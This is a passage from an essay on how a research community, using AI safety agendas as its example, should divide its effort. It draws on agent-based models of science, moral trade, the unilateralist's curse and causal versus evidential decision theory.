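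Sharing partial results can also slow a discovery. If scientists can publish the easy first stage, a strong scientist may take the credit for it and return to other work, even though she would have stayed to the end if only the complete answer earned credit. Bergstrom and colleagues don't conclude that sharing is usually bad, because it speeds up discovery when everyone has to take part. The delay comes from scientists choosing to leave early or never start.

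### When everyone hears the same news

So far the chemists' credences have been fixed. In practice people learn from one another's results, and Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, studied what happens when they learn quickly. His simulated scientists choose between methods without knowing which works better. In each round, each scientist uses the method they currently believe is best, then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Fully connected communities reached agreement sooner than sparsely connected ones but settled on the worse method more often.

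An invented example shows how this happens. An old treatment cures half of patients. A new one cures either 60% or 40%, and ten doctors each have a credence of 0.6 that it is the better treatment. One of them tries it first, on ten patients, and cures only four. Anyone who hears the result should lower their credence to 0.4. If all ten doctors hear it, they return to the old treatment and learn nothing more about the new one. Yet even if the new treatment is better, a trial of ten patients has a 17% chance of going this badly or worse. If it is better and only two colleagues hear the result, the other seven doctors will still try the new treatment and will probably find that it works.

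A drawback of slow communication is that most of a sparsely connected community may go on missing an insight that a few members already have, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023). Zollman found that strong initial convictions could also keep people exploring, because a few bad results wouldn't change their minds. But when he combined these convictions with sparse communication, disagreement lasted too long. In later simulations by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, sparse networks did better only when the problem was hard, for instance because the methods were nearly equal and each scientist collected little data.

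The doctors go wrong because each follows the own-credence rule one patient at a time, so their case doesn't show that scientists should hide their results. A doctor who also counted what the other nine would learn from another trial would have a good reason to run one. But she would also have a reason to let somebody else run it, since she gets the results either way. For this reason, Kummerfeld and Zollman expect scientists to do too little risky experimentation, as O'Connor (2019) reports in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*.

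### Mavericks and followers

The scientists in Kitcher's and Strevens's models know how many people are working on each method and agree about its chances. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg relaxed these assumptions slightly and found that the models behaved quite differently, according to Weisberg's *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Kitcher had anticipated part of this objection. He thought scientists didn't need exact probabilities, only a rough sense of whether a method had too many or too few people.

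In a 2009 paper, Weisberg and Muldoon represented a field as a landscape in which each point is a research approach and its height is how much scientists would learn from it. Scientists start on low ground and discover the shape of the landscape by moving around. Followers prefer approaches that have already worked for others, while mavericks avoid anything others have tried. Mavericks found the peaks much more often than followers. Adding a few mavericks to a group of followers helped the followers too, but a community of only mavericks did best.

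In 2015, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson disputed both the result and its interpretation. They traced part of the followers' poor performance to an error in how the simulation moved them, and showed that seeking new approaches is not always the best strategy. They also tried more complicated landscapes, called NK-landscapes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* expl
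ain, N is the number of components in an approach and K is how much each component's contribution depends on the others. When many components interact, copying one part of a successful approach can make your own worse, so learning from others is less useful.

Thoma (2013), in *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, asked why a community of mavericks would need any other kind of scientist. She distinguished explorers, who look for new approaches, from extractors, who work near other people's discoveries and develop them. In her model, a mixture of the two did better than either alone, provided that scientists could move far enough to reach a promising area and knew enough about what others were doing. Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists, by contrast, could only take small steps and see their immediate surroundings.

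Given these disagreements, there is little support for a general rule that researchers should be mavericks. The value of a new approach depends on whether anyone will build on it, and a follower who extends a discovery contributes more than one who repeats it. The researcher could explore by joining agent foundations, or by working in interpretability with a method that none of the 90 people there has used.

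### Who trains the next generation

A field's division of effort can change even if no researcher changes direction, because some groups train more of the next generation than others. O'Connor simulated 100 laboratories, roughly half doing safe work and half doing risky work. Safe projects succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit. Risky projects succeed less often but earn more when they do, and some laboratories are much better at them than others. At each step, an old laboratory closes and a student from a highly successful one opens a new laboratory that does the same type of work as the one they trained in.

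Risky laboratories often take over because a few do so well that their students get most of the openings, especially when competition is fierce. This depends on students inheriting their supervisor's rate of success. In one of O'Connor's settings, the best risky laboratories succeed 38% of the time, while the average for risky laboratories is about 12%. If a success earns five units, a top laboratory averages 1.9 per project, compared with 0.8 for a safe one. If its students have to find their own ideas, they average only about 0.6, less than they would have in safe work, so safe work spreads instead.

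O'Connor offers this as a possible explanation of why science might become more conservative, but the simulation can't show that it has. It does suggest another reason to be careful about treating an agenda's popularity as evidence of its promise. An interpretability researcher can often give a student the next experiment to run, while a theorist who has had one brilliant idea may have no similar follow-up work to pass on. Interpretability could therefore grow faster than theory even if both were equally promising.

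### When following your own beliefs works

Kitcher's chemists all have the same credences, which is the worst case for the rule of following one's own credences. When people disagree, following their own beliefs can spread them well across approaches, even if no one is aiming for that.

In the earlier example, a field has 100 people and two agendas, A and B, exactly one of which will turn out to matter. If returns are logarithmic, the best share of people for each agenda equals the group's credence in it, taken here as the average of its members' credences. Under the own-credence rule, each person joins the agenda they think more likely to matter, so the split is best when the share of people who favour A equals the average credence in A.

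The share of people working on A equals the average credence in A when the total credence A's supporters give B equals the total credence B's supporters give A. Suppose 70 people work on A and have a credence of 0.9 in it, while the other 30 work on B and have a credence of 0.23 in A. A's supporters give B 0.1 each, or 7 in total, and B's supporters give A 0.23 each, or about 7 in total. The average credence in A is therefore about 0.7, which matches the share of people working on it. If everyone were completely certain of one agenda or the other, the match would always be exact.

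The table compares this case with some others. The last column gives the number of people who would achieve the same total value if they were perfectly divided.

| Credences in A | Average | Split under the own-credence rule | Best split | Worth as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 people at 0.9, 30 at 0.23 | 0.70 | 70 in A, 30 in B | 70 in A, 30 in B | 100 people |
| 70 people at 0.6, 30 at 0.4 | 0.54 | 70 in A, 30 in B | 54 in A, 46 in B | 95 people |
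| 90 people at 0.75, 10 at 0.25 | 0.70 | 90 in A, 10 in B | 70 in A, 30 in B | 86 people |
| Everyone between 0.55 and 0.85 | 0.70 | Everyone in A | 70 in A, 30 in B | Nothing, if B is the one that matters |

A rough match is good enough. Even the 90 to 10 split, which the researcher faces, wastes only about a seventh of the field's effort. The danger is in the bottom row, where people disagree a good deal about how likely A is but all work on it because they all think it likelier than B.

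A community also ends up in the bottom row when its members copy one another's beliefs. If the 100 people in the top row discussed their views and all adopted the average, each would have a credence of 0.7 in A, and under the own-credence rule all of them would join it. An information cascade would also lead everyone to the same choice, but their shared credence would be less reliable. The marginal rule would still divide the 100 people 70 to 30, so the more the members of a field defer to one another, the more they need to consider where the others are working.

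With three or more agendas, a popular second choice can end up with nobody working on it. Suppose half the field has credences of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40 in agendas X, Y and Z, and the other half has 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40. Z has the highest average credence, at 0.40 against 0.30 for each of the others, but nobody works on it because it is nobody's first choice.

All this depends on averaging being the right way to pool credences, and it isn't when people have separate evidence that they could share. Suppose each of the 100 people has run an independent test that points to the right agenda 70% of the time, and 70 tests favour A while 30 favour B. Nobody's own test justifies a credence above 0.7, but together the tests make it practically certain that A is right. Nearly everyone should then work on A, and the 30 who follow their own results are wasting their time. Diverse beliefs are a good guide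 to dividing effort only when people would still disagree after they had shared their evidence. That is more likely when they disagree about what the problem is than when they each have different data.

### Harm, deadlines, talent and funders

All these models assume that research can't do harm. The return functions start at zero and rise, so a wrong guess wastes only the work that the person might have done elsewhere. But some AI safety research might help companies build dangerous systems faster. Suppose that each person in B would do 0.05 units of harm if A were the agenda that mattered. By the researcher's credences, the expected harm is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, which is more than the 0.03 units of good she would do by joining. A few enthusiasts following their own beliefs could then make everyone worse off.

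Most of the models also ignore deadlines, though Kitcher's version for choosing between theories allows for urgency. Putting everyone on the likelier theory gains u if it is true and loses u if it is false. Dividing them may settle which is true, which is worth a smaller amount, v. If p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it, dividing is better when

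p × v > (credence in the likelier theory − credence in the other) × u

Suppose the credences are 0.7 and 0.3, a difference of 0.4, and p is 0.8. If settling the question is worth three quarters of u, the left side is 0.6u, which is more than 0.4u, so the scientists should divide. If a deadline leaves so little time to use the answer that it is worth only a quarter of u, the left side falls to 0.2u and they should all back the favourite. So the case for a wide spread of agendas is weaker for someone who expects advanced AI very soon, unless work on the less likely agendas could produce useful results in time.

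Kitcher also leaves out differences in talent. Bergstrom and colleagues include them, but the scientists in their model have only one big problem to choose. If one of the ten people in agent foundations produces as much as twenty ordinary researchers, the group has the equivalent of 29 people, and the advantage of joining it falls from a factor of 3.9 to 1.3.

The models also assume that scientists choose their own work, but often they can do only what someone will pay for. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions do much of the dividing, and that training and recruitment matter because it is hard to move scientists from one method to another later. Suppose one funder pays for 80 of the field's 100 posts and puts them all in A because it has a credence of 0.7 in that agenda. If the other 20 people split 14 to 6, the field has 94 people in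 A and 6 in B, and achieves as much as 76 people would if they were divided well. The same funder could reach the best split by paying for 56 posts in A and 24 in B, even if the people it hired ignored what everyone else was doing.

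## Compromise and restraint among people who disagree

People who have shared all their evidence can still disagree because they value different things or interpret the evidence differently. Even if each of them then follows the marginal rule perfectly, the group can end up with a division of work that every member thinks is worse than another they could have had.

### Free riding among altruists

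Suppose a utilitarian, who wants to maximise everyone's wellbeing, and an environmentalist, who values nature for its own sake, each have $1,000 to give away. Both want more work on climate change. But the utilitarian thinks money does 1.5 times as much good in AI safety as in climate change, the environmentalist thinks the same of conservation, and neither sees any value in the other's favourite. In the table, one unit is the value of $1,000 spent on climate change. Each cell gives the total value to the utilitarian, then to the environmentalist.

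| | Environmentalist funds conservation | Environmentalist funds climate work |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian funds AI safety** | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 1 |
| **Utilitarian funds climate work** | 1, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

The utilitarian gains half a unit by choosing AI safety over climate work, whatever the environmentalist does. The environmentalist has the same reason to choose conservation, so they each get 1.5 units when they could have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, but both would do better if both cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, collective action has the same structure with many players.

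Sbehmer (2020), in *Effective altruism and free riding*, uses the example to argue that people trying to do good face such dilemmas almost all the time. A third donor with a favourite of the same kind would make cooperation worth 3 units to each of them, twice what they get by acting separately. (Sbehmer puts the gain at 50%, but these payoffs make it 100%.)

In general, each donor ignores what a donation is worth to people with other values. Causes that many people value somewhat therefore get too little money, while causes that some people value and others consider harmful get too much. For example, the two sides of the abortion debate pay for campaigns that cancel each other out. Persuasion can also get too much money, even when the causes themselves are harmless. If the utilitarian pays for a campaign that turns conservation donors into AI safety donors, the environmentalist loses.

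Disagreement about facts does the same damage while it lasts. For example, everyone ranked Agenda Z second, and nobody worked on it. Independent replication of alignment papers may be another case, since it would help researchers on every agenda but few would put it ahead of their own project.

In Sbehmer's view, 80,000 Hours' framework for comparing problems encourages people to free ride on others. People who use it estimate marginal value by their own values, and it implies that they will find the highest returns in causes they value much more than others do. Climate change threatens economies, poor people, animals and wild places, so people with many different values pay to prevent it, and effective altruists leave it to them because it isn't neglected. Sbehmer doesn't conclude that they should stop, because if nobody else is cooperating and that would be hard to change, each person may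 as well fund their own favourite cause.

One commenter objected that the example works only because the donors consider their favourites only slightly better than climate work. If each donor thinks their favourite is ten times better, cooperation helps only if there are more than ten donors, and the commenter counted only about four schools of effective altruist donors. Sbehmer replied that this follows from assuming constant returns. Under logarithmic returns, two donors who value a cause in common but disagree about the others can always gain by cooperating.

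That is true, but the gain can be tiny. With logarithmic returns and the original values, the two donors acting separately would give climate work $500 between them, while the best joint plan would give it $800. To each donor, switching to the joint plan would be worth as much as a 5.6% increase in both their budgets. If each valued their favourite ten times as highly as climate work, the equivalent increase would be 1.7%, and at a hundred times it would be only 0.2%. Sbehmer replies that people so far apart have more to lose from each other's attempts at persuasion, so they could still gain by agreeing to limit those attempts.

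Cooperation also needs a partner who notices what you do and might respond. Another commenter doubted that the climate movement could decide to help AI safety in return for a donation. Sbehmer agreed, and was more worried about imitation. If climate donors learned to look for causes that were neglected by the standards of their own values, they might leave climate work for causes that hardly anyone else cares about.

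AI safety may be one of the shared causes that get too little money, since most people want to avoid dying. If Americans value avoiding one death at about $5 million, then lowering the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth roughly $1.5 trillion to them alone. For someone who accepts that estimate, the marginal rule and cooperation with the public are both reasons to work in the field, though they may support different work within it.

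### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In its example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul gives to poverty charities and doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. If he agrees, each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they value much more.

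80,000 Hours applies this to a choice between two options, which you and the other members of your community rate differently.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| **Your estimate of its value** | 10 | 11 |
| **Others' estimate** | 30 | 10 |

If you consider only your own estimates, you will choose B. 80,000 Hours thinks you should often choose A, partly because you may be wrong about A. If you gave the others' estimates the same weight as your own, you would rate A at 20 and B at 10.5, and there would be no conflict. But if you already allowed for their opinions in your estimates of 10 and 11, you can't count those opinions again.

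Even then, you lose one unit by choosing A and the others gain 20, so they could easily offer you something worth more than one unit in return. Negotiating takes time, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is usually better to choose A without a deal and rely on goodwill. Suppose the others will later face the reverse choice, in which giving up one unit would bring you 20. Choosing A now is worthwhile if it makes them more than five percentage points more likely to help you than they would otherwise have been.

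Goodwill works best among people who deal with one another repeatedly. In 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma many times. The winner was tit for tat, a program that cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move. In a real community, people also hear how you treated others. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends helping by default but withdrawing help from people who repeatedly take it and give nothing back.

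Nobody can check the estimates this method relies on, and people who know that others will compromise have a reason to exaggerate how much they care. The case for choosing A is strongest when you give up little by choosing it and have independent grounds to believe the others' estimate of 30.

People with different priorities can also trade when they would achieve more by working together. Say two researchers would each get 5 units of value from working alone, and a joint project would be worth 8 to the one who chose the topic and 4 to the other. Neither will join the other's project for 4 units when working alone yields 5. Ord suggests tossing a coin for the topic, which gives each an expected 6 units. Alternatively, the one who chooses the topic could donate to the other's favourite charity.

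### Swapping jobs

One proposal extends moral trade to careers. People would work where they fit best, even in a cause they don't rank first, in exchange for others doing the same. Suppose Allison thinks animal suffering is the most important cause, but she has a doctorate in machine learning and experience in policy. Bettina now thinks AI is far more important, but she is an economist who used to campaign for farm animals. Each would produce 10 units in the cause that suits her and 4 in the cause she prefers. If Allison works on AI and Bettina works on animal suffering, each cause gets 10 units, compared with 4 if both follow their preferences.

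The swap is another prisoner's dilemma. If Bettina keeps to it and Allison doesn't, animals get 14 units and AI safety gets none. Allison would prefer that to the swap only if she sees little value in AI safety. If she values a unit of AI safety at more than 0.4 units of animal welfare, she should take the AI job whatever Bettina does, because 10 units of AI safety are then worth more to her than 4 units of animal welfare. So people who see the least value in each other's causes have the most need of a deal and also the most to gain by breaking it.

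Swaps should be easier within a field. To leave crowding aside, suppose that interpretability and agent foundations had 50 people each. The researcher has a credence of 0.7 in interpretability and 0.3 in agent foundations, and a colleague has the reverse. If each would be 1.5 times as productive in the agenda the other prefers, neither would move alone, because 0.3 × 1.5 is less than 0.7. But if they swapped, their combined work would be worth 50% more by either one's credences.

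People sometimes do one side of such a swap without a partner in mind. 80,000 Hours cites Greg Lewis, who studied medicine and chose to work on biological risks partly because he was well placed to. It recommends that people with a medical background consider the same work even if they think AI is more pressing.

Ord says that a moral trade requires two kinds of trust. The first is factual trust, or confidence that the other party is keeping the deal. The parties can get it by checking on each other or by depositing money that anyone who breaks the deal will lose. The second is counterfactual trust, or confidence that the other party wouldn't have done the same thing without a deal. This is harder, because even Paul can't be sure that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. A long record of past choices helps. The problem is worst when someone gives up little by making a concession.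 In the example of the two options, you rate A at 10 and B at 11, so the others may well suspect that you would have chosen A without a deal.

Careers add further difficulties. Paul can start eating meat again the day Victoria stops donating, but if Bettina quits after five years, Allison can't easily turn her experience in AI into a job in animal welfare. The risk is greater for whichever of them has learned skills that are useless elsewhere. Their beliefs may also change. Bettina only recently came to put AI first, and if she returned to her earlier view, Allison would be spending her career on a cause that neither of them thought most important. It may be hard to stay motivated for years by somebody else's priorities, although this probably matters less in operations or software than in research, where the work often depends on beliefs about the cause.

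Trading a job for money avoids some of this. Allison could take the AI job if a donor who cares about AI agreed to give to an animal charity every year she stayed. If either stopped, the other could soon stop too.

There are few real markets for moral trade. Before the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different states who wanted to swap votes. In 2012, the site Repledge planned to let Republican and Democratic donors cancel out each other's donations and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions. Pelc (2025) studied attitudes to moral trade and concluded that it is promising in polarised societies, though much depends on how the exchange works. However, a favourable attitude to a single exchange is only weak evidence that people would keep to a deal about their careers.

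### The unilateralist's curse

Swaps deal with how people divide their effort. A different problem arises when any one person, acting alone, can affect everybody. In 1859, Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

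*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this should happen often, even among people who care only about the common good. Each person estimates the value of an act and does it if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so any one person's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But the act happens if even one person approves of it, and the most optimistic person's estimate is usually too high. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

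If the act's true value V is negative, N people can each do it, and their errors are independent, then

chance that somebody does it = 1 − F(−V)^N

Here F(−V) is the chance that one person's error is too small to make the act look good. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has an 84% chance of correctly judging the act to be harmful. The chance that all five people in a group do so is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. That chance rises to 82% with ten people and 97% with twenty.

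### Votes, thresholds and vetoes

People in this position can start by comparing their evidence and reasoning. But talking doesn't always produce agreement, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act. They then need a rule for deciding while they still disagree. The table uses the same model to compare some rules for five people. It also includes an act that is truly worth +1, since a rule that prevented every act would be useless.

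| Rule | Chance of doing an act worth −1 | Chance of doing an act worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on their own estimate | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One person decides for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote, or the median estimate | 3% | 97% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Anyone may act, but only if their estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| Nobody acts if two or more object | 0.3% | 82% |
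| Nobody acts if anyone objects | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote does nearly as well as averaging the estimates and is less sensitive to one person's wild guess. It gives the same answer as the median, because the middle of five estimates is positive exactly when at least three are. 80,000 Hours recommends following the median view on risky actions. People who can't hold a vote can try to guess its result, as Bostrom and colleagues also suggest, though optimists tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

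People can follow a presumption of restraint without communicating, by requiring a higher estimate of an act's value before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, for people who initially consider good and bad acts equally likely, the best threshold is 0.54 in a group of two and about 1 in a group of four. Someone in a group of four whose estimate is exactly 1 should expect the act to be worth about nothing, once she allows for the other three having lower estimates. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains that people largely avoid the curse if they allow for their own fallibility instead of taking their estimates at face value. In the table, a threshold of 1 reduces the chance of the harmful act from 58% to 11%.

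Restraint goes too far when one objection is enough to stop an act. The most pessimistic person then decides, and the group misses more than half of the good acts in the table. Such a rule would also stop work on AI safety. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, by someone who had spent two years in the field, argues that preventing human extinction might do harm, because the survivors could spread factory farming to other planets. The post recommends dividing effort among worldviews and giving more weight to personal fit, which is a more workable response to deep moral disagreement than a veto.

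All the figures assume that people make independent mistakes, so a vote is less reliable among people who have all read the same flawed report. A vote among those who can build a technology can also leave out many opponents, because people who thought it too dangerous may never have learned how to build it. Letting everyone affected vote would avoid that bias but might be impossible to organise in time.

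Existing institutions can sometimes restrain people who disagree about whether to go ahead. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. They kept to the pause until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. National laws work less well when the danger is international, because the work can still go ahead in the most permissive country.

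The main objection to this restraint is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear whether their principle would have done more good than harm in the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that so many other pressures discouraged independent action in the past that the curse may have helped to offset them.

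The historical record is a good reason to adjust the threshold, but it doesn't remove the curse. If lone dissenters have usually been right about some kind of act, people should require less confidence before doing it. A lower threshold is easier to accept for leaking documents about a war than for releasing a new organism, where a single mistake could be permanent.

### Dangerous acts and harmless research

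When people overrate a harmless research agenda, they mainly waste their own time. Suppose that working on the agenda is worth one unit less than what they would otherwise do, and that they misjudge its value as in the model. About 16 out of 100 people will join it by mistake and waste a unit each, and the proportion is the same among 1,000 people. But if any one of 100 people could release something dangerous, somebody almost certainly would, and everyone would suffer the harm.

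When research is harmless, letting optimists act on their own estimates can be useful because it helps spread people across agendas. A majority vote on the most promising agenda would put everyone in interpretability and no one in agent foundations. The marginal rule also limits the damage from misplaced optimism, because each person who joins an agenda makes it less attractive to the next.

Some research lies between these cases. If a few colleagues think interpretability helps companies build dangerous systems faster, the researcher should take that into account when she estimates its value. But one more person in a group of 90 would probably add little to any such harm, so their objection doesn't make her choice of job a decision for the whole field. Publishing is different if she later discovers a technique that could make models much more dangerous, because any member of her team could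 release it and nobody could take it back. She should find out what informed colleagues think, without circulating the details, and hold back if most of them believe that publishing would do more harm than good.

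## If many people reason as you do

Suppose 90 people work in interpretability (agenda A) and 10 in agent foundations (agenda B). A newcomer with credences of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B who follows the marginal rule should join B. But if 100 newcomers with the same credences apply the rule to the same headcounts at the same time, they will all join B, which will then no longer have a shortage of people.

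### A hundred newcomers at once

With logarithmic returns, the value the newcomers add depends on how they divide.

| How the 100 newcomers divide | Calculation | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| All join A | 0.7 × ln(190/90) | 0.52 |
| 90 join A and 10 join B | 0.7 × ln 2 + 0.3 × ln 2 | 0.69 |
| All join B | 0.3 × ln 11 | 0.72 |
| 50 join A and 50 join B | 0.7 × ln(140/90) + 0.3 × ln 6 | 0.85 |

They do best by splitting evenly, because that leaves 140 people in A and 60 in B, which matches their credences. If they all join B, they do hardly better than by copying the field's existing proportions. One more person would then add 0.0078 in A and 0.0027 in B, so any of them could have done almost three times as much good by going to A.

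The rule does worse as the group grows. If 305 or more newcomers all joined A, the result would be better than if they all joined B, yet each would still calculate that B was the better choice.

Each newcomer's arithmetic was right for the field as it stood in the spring. If they had arrived one at a time and rechecked the headcounts before choosing, they would have ended up evenly split. The problem arises when people choose at the same time or use out-of-date figures. A whole year's graduates could end up in the same place by relying on a popular survey of the field that is a year old.

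### Predicting the crowd

A newcomer can correct for this by forecasting what the others will do. If she expects 49 or fewer of the other 99 to join B, she should join B, and if she expects 50 or more, she should join A. This is ordinary reasoning about cause and effect, because her choice doesn't change what the others do.

Such forecasts are hard to make when everyone makes the same one. Arthur's *The El Farol Bar Problem* describes a bar in Santa Fe that people enjoy only when it isn't too crowded, which in the usual version means that fewer than 60% of them go. If they all expect a quiet night, the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, it is empty. In the same way, if all the newcomers expect a rush into B, they will all join A.

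The only forecast that stays true when newcomers act on it is that about half will join each agenda. But one more person is then worth 0.005 in either, so the forecast gives no newcomer a reason to choose A or B.

A newcomer's own inclinations can improve her forecast of what others will choose. Fullhart (2024), in *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, cites psychological research in which people tended to give higher estimates of how common a behaviour was if they behaved that way themselves. This is partly bias, but people also estimated a group's responses more accurately after being asked how they would respond themselves. So if a newcomer feels drawn to B after reading a persuasive post, she can treat that as evidence that other readers will be too and that B will be crowded, which is a reason to avoid it.

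### Causal and evidential decision theory

It is more controversial whether she should treat her choice itself as evidence of what the others will do. Under causal decision theory (CDT), a person chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that would be the best news, meaning the one that goes with the highest expected value once she counts the act as evidence. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, give formulas for both:

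CDT: value of an act = sum over outcomes of P(the outcome would happen if I did the act) × value of the outcome

EDT: value of an act = sum over outcomes of P(the outcome, given that I do the act) × value of the outcome

The formulas differ only in the probability they use. They give different answers when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis showed that this can happen in a prisoner's dilemma. Fullhart presents his version with money in place of prison sentences. You and a partner, in separate rooms, each choose whether to stay silent or inform on the other, and each of you cares only about your own money.

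| | Partner stays silent | Partner informs |
|---|---|---|
| **You stay silent** | $1,000,000 each | You get $0, partner gets $1,001,000 |
| **You inform** | You get $1,001,000, partner gets $0 | $1,000 each |

Under CDT, you should inform. Your choice can't affect your partner's, and whatever your partner does, informing gets you an extra $1,000.

Under EDT, the answer depends on how alike the two of you are. Let c be the chance that you both make the same choice, and suppose it is the same whichever choice you make. Staying silent is then worth 1,000,000 × c on average. Informing is worth 1,000 × c + 1,001,000 × (1 − c). Staying silent is better when

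1,000,000c > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000c

which means that c must be greater than 0.5005. At that point, your partner is only a tenth of a percentage point more likely to stay silent if you do than if you inform. A tenth of a percentage point of a million dollars is $1,000, exactly what you give up by staying silent. So when the other person's choice matters this much to you, an extremely weak correlation is enough to change what you should do under EDT.

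Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same advice for partners who think alike. As Levinstein and Soares explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, you ask what would happen if the decision procedure you share with your partner produced each answer, and you pick the answer with the better result.

Two followers of EDT who know they are alike will probably leave with a million dollars each, while two followers of CDT will leave with $1,000 each. Evidentialists take this as an argument for their theory. Causal theorists reply that a person who stayed silent and got a million could have had $1,001,000 by informing. On their view, followers of EDT do well because their partners stay silent, and followers of CDT get as much as they can when their partners inform.

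### When the newcomers share an aim

Lewis's prisoners are selfish. Fullhart points out that if both cared about their combined winnings, staying silent would be the right choice under CDT too, because informing gains one of them $1,000 and costs the other a million. The newcomers also share a goal, so the two theories agree on what they should do more often than the prisoner's dilemma suggests.

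Neither Fullhart nor MacAskill and colleagues apply the theories to crowded fields, but the invented example can show where they would disagree. Suppose a newcomer has to pick A or B outright and is certain that the other 99 will choose as she does. Under EDT, she compares 0.72 with 0.52 and joins B. Under CDT, if she expects the others to be in B, she joins A, where she adds nearly three times as much. (If she then concludes that they will all have reasoned their way to A as well, she should go back to B, and so on.)

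The disagreement disappears when the correlation is weak. Say she expects 60 of the others to join B. Learning that she had joined B would raise her estimate to 62, and learning that she had joined A would lower it to 57. B will probably have too many people, so she should join A under either theory. Under CDT, she counts only the effect of her own move, so choosing A is worth about 0.0012. Under EDT, she also counts her choice as evidence that fewer of the others joined B, which raises the value to about 0.0066.

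If people share an aim and returns diminish smoothly, a weak correlation between their choices makes the choice more important under EDT but usually doesn't change which option is best. If B needs more people, she should want to join it and be glad to learn that others are joining.

### Splitting up without talking

A group of identical reasoners can't split by reasoning alone, since any argument that leads one of them to choose B leads them all to choose it. In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, Hofstadter (1985) imagines a trillionaire who writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whichever of them sends a telegram, provided that only one does. They aren't allowed to discuss it. Nobody wins if they all send a telegram or if none of them does.

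Their best plan is for each to send a telegram with a probability of one in twenty, for instance by rolling a twenty-sided die. The chance that exactly one of them sends a telegram is then (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%. The post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* quotes Hofstadter's argument that if reasoning leads one of them to an answer, it will lead the others there too. He saw this as a belief that rational people reason alike, and denied that it involved any mysterious causation.

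The newcomers have an easier problem because they don't need to get the numbers exactly right. If each tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, there is about a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 of them will join B. Anywhere in that range, they add at least 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the perfect split.

The right probability of joining B depends on how many newcomers there are. With 29 or fewer, they should all join B. With 1,000, each should join B with probability 0.32, so that the field ends up with 770 people in A and 330 in B.

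Under EDT, a newcomer has a reason to toss the coin, because her doing so is evidence that the others will too. Under CDT, if she expects the others to toss coins, A and B are equally good for her, so she loses nothing by tossing a coin but has no particular reason to.

People differ, however, and choosing by fit can divide them between areas better than tossing coins. Suppose that half the newcomers would be 1.5 times as productive in A as in B, and the reverse would be true for the other half. They add 1.07 if everyone goes where they fit best, but only 0.96 if they toss coins, because many then end up in the area that suits them less.

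Personal judgement can also lead the newcomers to choose different work. Suppose they start with different independent impressions of B, mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, with half of them above 0.3. What they achieve depends on how they use those impressions, and we can value it here using their average credence in B, 0.3.

| Each newcomer joins B if their impression of it is | Who joins B | Value added |
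|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 (the own-credence rule) | Almost nobody | About 0.52 |
| Above 0.1 (the marginal rule with current headcounts) | Almost everybody | About 0.72 |
| Above 0.3 (more favourable than most newcomers' impressions) | About half | About 0.85 |

With the last rule, a newcomer joins B if she is more optimistic about it than her peers. Tossing coins would produce the same numbers, but people who join an agenda because they see more in it than others do will probably work harder and have more ideas about where to start. Unlike a coin, the rule also adjusts to evidence. If a strong new result in agent foundations raises everyone's impression of B, more than half of the newcomers will be above 0.3 and more will join B.

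This gives a newcomer a reason to follow her own view even if she thinks the average of everyone's views is more accurate. If all 100 adopted the average before choosing, only coin flips and differences in fit would lead them to choose different work.

But this is a reason for her to choose between two worthwhile agendas based on how her view differs from her peers'. It doesn't support ranking agendas by promise and ignoring what others will do, which in this case would lead nearly everyone to join A. She also needs some idea of what her peers think. If she overestimates their enthusiasm for B, she may wrongly leave it to them.

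### Work that needs several people

EDT makes more difference when a person's contribution achieves nothing unless enough others contribute too. Economists call the results of such efforts lumpy goods. An election is an example, because one more vote matters only when the result is extremely close.

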